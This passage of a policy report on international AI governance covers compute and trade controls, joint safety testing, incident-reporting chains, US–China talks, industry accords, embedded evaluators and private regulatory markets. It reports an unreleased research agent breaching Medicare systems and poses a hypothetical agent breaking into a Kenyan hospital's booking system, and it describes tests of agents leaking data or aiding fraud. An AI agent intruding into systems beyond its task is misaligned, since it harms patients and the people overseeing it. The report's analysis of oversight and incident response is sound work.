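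### Open weights, cheaper training, trade law and absent powers

Controlling market access gives governments little power over an open-weight model, because people in a certified country can download it without buying anything. A regulator can still act against a business that builds the model into a product, or tell cloud providers not to host it. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so regulators would not detect most private use. The best time to intervene is therefore during training, which may take place in a country outside the agreement.

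The AI Diffusion Rule deliberately exempted models with open weights. Its model controls covered only closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). A developer could have avoided needing a licence to share such a model abroad by publishing its weights publicly.

More efficient training gradually weakens limits on chips, just as it weakens the EU's compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, and 750 chips, which fall below the new US limit, could perform that many in about four months. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would then supervise more universities and small companies that pose little danger. Compute controls are better at slowing down anyone who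 wants the most powerful current model than at keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach for long.

International trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security interests, as long as the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel may consider how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much it limits trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably be allowed.

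Their argument is weakest on the last question. A country whose careful developer could not export might say that importers should test the model instead, since that would restrict trade less than banning everything from an uncertified country. The importers could answer that tests miss too much and that somebody has to supervise the developer. The new US chip rule seems more exposed to complaints of discrimination. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, but companies with US headquarters are exempt if they report to the government. A Malaysian cloud company could reasonably see that as protection for its American competitors, although Washington would invoke national security. Such a dispute might never reach a final ruling, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 for lack of judges.

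A major power that stays out is a much bigger problem. If the United States refused to join a certification scheme, the members would have to either ban American models that their own companies depend on or exempt them, which would make the certificate meaningless. Toma estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI compute, which suggests how one-sided such a ban would be. The members could not credibly threaten to withhold chips either, because the leading designs are American.

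The United States and its allies can deny China advanced chips, but this gives China a strong reason to build its own, and the more it succeeds, the less effective the threat becomes. A developer that sells mainly within China and trains on Chinese chips would lose little if foreign governments cut off its access to their markets or chips.

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade a major power to join, but it would also give that power more influence over the standards. They also consider starting with a small club of like-minded countries, which could agree sooner and share more information but would have less legitimacy elsewhere.

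The United States can already apply, on its own, the kind of trade pressure that a certification scheme would use. It has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule. Washington can use such pressure for whatever goals it has at the time, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed that allies can lose access too.

Conditions on access to markets and chips would work best on smaller countries that might otherwise attract developers with lax rules, because those countries need both foreign customers and foreign chips. The conditions would work worst on the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

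## Shared testing, incident reporting and help for weaker regulators

A small country can use another country's tests, hear about an accident in time to respond, or borrow an expert, even though it cannot force the United States or China to change their rules. This kind of cooperation, almost all of it voluntary, is meant to reduce the harm caused by differences between national laws without removing those differences.

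In their November report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and colleagues recommend five lines of coordination, none of which binds anyone.

| Line of coordination | What participants would share | Who would have to act | Gap it would narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Test methods, tasks and results | Government testers, developers | Different results for the same model |
| Verification | Records of what a company promised, what testers found and what it fixed | Developers, outside auditors | Promises that nobody can check |
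| Incidents | Reports in a common format, including near misses | Developers, national contact points | Warnings that stop at borders |
| AI agents and open models | Records of what an agent did and who released or altered a model | Developers, companies that adapt their models | Harm that nobody can trace |
| Capacity building | Cheap tools, training, materials in local languages | Richer countries and institutions | Regulators without staff or equipment |

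Zeng and colleagues would start with exchanges of methods and small pilots, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of test results. That order is sensible because mutual recognition is dangerous while some testers are much weaker than others.

### Joint testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that test AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network cannot approve or block a model,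 and no member has to act on its findings.

Members have run three joint exercises. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, from July 2025, which tested AI agents. The list of participants includes every member except the United States.

Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The tests used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material and checked the answers in their own languages. The safer of the two models tested behaved acceptably in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. The best results in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison only weakly suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

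The participants also tried using two AI models as judges, which would save a poor regulator a lot of money. The models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were more lenient in most languages. A regulator that relied on them alone would probably pass some agents that human reviewers would fail.

Britain led a second set of tests, which measured how well two models could hack into practice systems. Faults in the test machines affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. Such faults can make two honest laboratories disagree. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and machine faults affected 20 of the 50 failures. A laboratory that counts every task would report a success rate of 50%, while one that excludes the faulty tasks would report 62.5% (50 out of 80). If the laboratories were in different countries, and both countries required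 extra safeguards for models that scored above 60%, the model would need them in only one.

Shared methods can remove this kind of accidental difference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first guidance on good practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, keep conditions comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and record what happened. But joint testing has so far done little to help a hospital or ministry work out which product is safe. The third exercise was mainly about methods, and the participants did not name the models.

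### How an incident notice would travel

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's booking system in Kenya. It gets in through a flaw in software that hospitals in other countries also use. For a warning to reach everyone who needs it, several people have to act:

1. **The developer notices the intrusion.** OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old tests, so a notice may fail to start at all.
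2. **The developer decides whether it has to report.** As with the Medicare breach, California requires no report if nobody was injured, and the EU's duties may not cover an unreleased model, so the notice can lawfully stop here.
3. **The developer tells its own authorities.** If a patient was injured because an urgent appointment disappeared, the developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.
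4. **The authorities warn Kenya.** S.B. 53 allows the office to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary, but without names.
5. **Kenyan officials find the right hospital.** They need a contact point that someone reads every day, and they need to know who runs the system.
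6. **Somebody warns the other countries.** The developer may not know who else uses the software, and Kenya has no general duty to tell them.

Today the notice would most likely stop at the second or fourth step, unless the developer chose to write to the hospital directly, as OpenAI eventually wrote to the agency in Australia.

The number of steps matters even if everyone is fairly reliable. If each of the first five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning reaches the hospital in only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Sending the notice straight to a Kenyan contact point would remove one step and raise this to 41%. Also requiring reports of every unauthorised intrusion, whether or not it hurt anyone, would remove the second step and raise it to 51%.

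Zeng and colleagues suggest specialist contact points in each country, deadlines for responding, and a common form that describes the incident, the systems involved and the type and severity of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 that could supply the form. Governments can adapt the framework to their own rules, but it does not require them to send any reports. Zeng and colleagues also recommend joint exercises like Polaris II, in which the World Health Organization tested in April 2026 how countries would share information during a disease outbreak. Such exercises would quickly reveal whether any contact point was failing to read its messages.

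Governments would have to keep part of each notice secret, because criminals could use a description of an unrepaired flaw. The hospital needs the technical details at once, but the public can wait until other users have repaired their systems.

### The US–China incident channel

Rival powers can also use incident notices to tell each other that an incident was an accident. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

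In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" and the White House statement to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff the channel on each side.

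The US and Chinese governments have also begun regular talks. China's vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September and the two sides scheduled the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (udn). Before leaving for China in November, Bessent said the talks should also cover how to test advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before that meeting, Washington had issued its new rule on renting chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed.

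No one is publicly known to have used the channel in a real incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. That seems right, because officials who have never exchanged a routine message will find it hard to judge an alarming one. Even if the channel worked perfectly, it would connect only two governments, so Kenya would still depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

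### The UN and Shanghai bodies

Most countries are outside both the US–China talks and the testing network. They can discuss AI at the United Nations, and they can join a new organisation that China has started.

| Body | What participants share | Power over companies or governments | Main steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yearly summaries of the research | None | The General Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026 |
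| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments' experience and proposals | None | The founding resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI development and governance | None over companies in other countries | 29 countries signed in July 2026 |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in a 2025 resolution, one of several UN measures that the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research, but do not test models. Their summaries could give a ministry that cannot afford its own scientific advisers the same evidence as a rich one. The United States voted against the appointments, which weakens the panel's standing in the country where most leading developers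 are based.

The World AI Cooperation Organization grew out of China's 2025 proposal for a new body based in Shanghai. China has presented it largely as a way to help developing countries benefit from AI. The July signing is its most important documented step, but signing does not in itself provide testers, equipment or a system for passing on warnings. The organization could provide valuable training for countries outside the testing network. It could also make standards more fragmented if it promoted test methods that the Network's members did not accept, because developers would then have to repeat tests and small regulators would have to choose between two sets of tools.

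### The White House accord and evaluators inside laboratories

Companies can also set common standards for themselves. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems unintentionally.
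- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the ceremony without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore hire evaluators with very different standards and both keep their promise. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which governments might later write into law.

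The accord could narrow the differences between American developers, but it would help foreign regulators less. The outside evaluator reports to the company's board, so a foreign agency learns of a problem only if the company chooses to disclose it.

Some developers have promised to go further by embedding evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. This could help with unreleased models. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have asked how the company was containing its research agents, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the Medicare breach.

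More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose their methods and the limits of their access, and examine serious incidents as well as models. Under these conditions, no frontier developer should own an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings, and each company should bring in several organisations and let them disagree publicly. The conditions do not bind the companies, which can still decide whom to invite and when to end the arrangement.

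The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point that access does not guarantee a useful result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An evaluator with full access to a laboratory could still miss what its agents will do on the open internet.

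#### Hassabis's standards body

Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for a US standards body, all participating laboratories would use the same evaluator, so none could look for a more lenient one, and their results would be easier to compare. FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision, is a somewhat similar body.

The least careful laboratory could refuse to take part while participation was voluntary, and tests before release would miss models that developers keep for internal use. If the industry funded the shared body and supplied most of its experts, it could capture the body and lower standards for every member at once. Foreign governments would benefit most if the body shared its results with them, but they would have no say in its rules.

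### Markets for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue for competition between regulators, with governments in charge. They note that technology companies can spend far more on building AI than governments can on learning to regulate it. They hope a new market will draw money and engineers into regulation.

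Under their proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or charities. Every car maker must hire one of them, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator decides how to reach the target. It might analyse data from the cars, require changes to the software and fine companies that break its rules. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that misses the target.

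Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience while all meeting the same government safety target. One regulator could hold licences in many countries, so a developer would deal with the same inspectors in each, even if governments set different targets. Poorer countries could benefit from richer countries' checks. Clark and Hadfield recognise that if every government relies on the others to oversee the private regulators, none may do it properly.

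California's S.B. 813, a bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version of the private regulation that Clark and Hadfield would make compulsory. The attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models. To attract developers, the bill offered those who were certified a defence against lawsuits over injuries and damaged property. That defence would make a wrongly granted certificate more damaging, since people harmed by the model could find it harder to win compensation.

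#### Companies that choose a lenient regulator

The main objection to a market for regulators is that companies will hire the most lenient one. The American insurer AIG did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. It bought a small savings and loan association, which placed the group under the Office of Thrift Supervision, possibly the laxest federal banking regulator. The office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. It also persuaded the mortgage lender Countrywide to leave another federal regulator by offering more favourable treatment. Congress abolished the office after the crisis. Private AI regulators would also depend on their clients' fees, so they too would be tempted to attract clients by being lenient.

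Clark and Hadfield's safeguards include a legal requirement that private regulators be independent of the companies they supervise. Governments could limit each regulator's market share, and would audit results and revoke licences. Rivals would have a reason to expose a regulator that won clients by cheating. A government might also find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand AI companies. But Clark and Hadfield concede that the system would work only as well as governments were able and willing to enforce it.

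These safeguards work best against frequent harm. If one regulator's clients cause 5,000 car accidents a year and a similar group causes 1,000, officials will soon notice. But suppose the harm is a rare disaster, with a 2% chance each year among a careful regulator's clients and a 10% chance among a lenient one's. After five years, the careful regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one would still have a 59% chance. A government that waited for results would often renew both licences. It could instead test the regulators' work by attacking their clients' systems, which Clark and Hadfield suggest for drones.

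Frontier AI also has very few developers. If six of them divided their business equally among three private regulators, each regulator would lose half its income if one of its two clients left. Clark and Hadfield accept that competition may fail in such a small market.

A government could remove the temptation by choosing each company's regulator. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Clark and Hadfield want, but that seems worthwhile for the most dangerous models.

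### Countries that cannot test models themselves

A country without its own testers needs money, people and tools, and help with only one of these may achieve little. Free software is useless to a ministry with nobody to run it, and a trained tester may soon leave for a better-paid job at a technology company.

Countries could share the cost of testing staff. Suppose a small testing team costs 3 million a year and each of eight neighbouring countries can spare 400,000. None could afford a team alone, but together they would have 3.2 million. Each would still need an official who could explain what local hospitals or banks use AI for and act on the test results.

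The UN Secretary-General has reported to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity building. A regulator that depends on yearly donations will find it hard to offer permanent jobs. Zeng and colleagues therefore call for long-term technical support and for tools that countries can maintain themselves. They would judge a programme partly by whether people still use and update its tools, which is a better measure than how many officials attended a course.

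A regulator with few resources also has to decide what not to test. France's AI evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends first identifying which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with a quick check and going further only if that finds something. For instance, a health ministry choosing between two translation systems could first try both on 50 common medical instructions in the local language. If one makes dangerous mistakes, the ministry can rule it out without an expensive study.

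A test becomes less informative when it is widely known, because developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The US government's testing centre and the company Scale AI have developed DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that it was important to keep the questions from the models. Security is another reason for secrecy. Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

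Countries with strong testing institutes could keep such questions secret and run the tests for others. A regulator in Ghana would then receive the result, an explanation of the method and a contact, though it would have to trust a foreign institute. It could reserve its own staff for work that outsiders do badly, such as writing tests in local languages. Kenya has already written tasks for the Network's joint exercise and checked agents' behaviour in Kiswahili.
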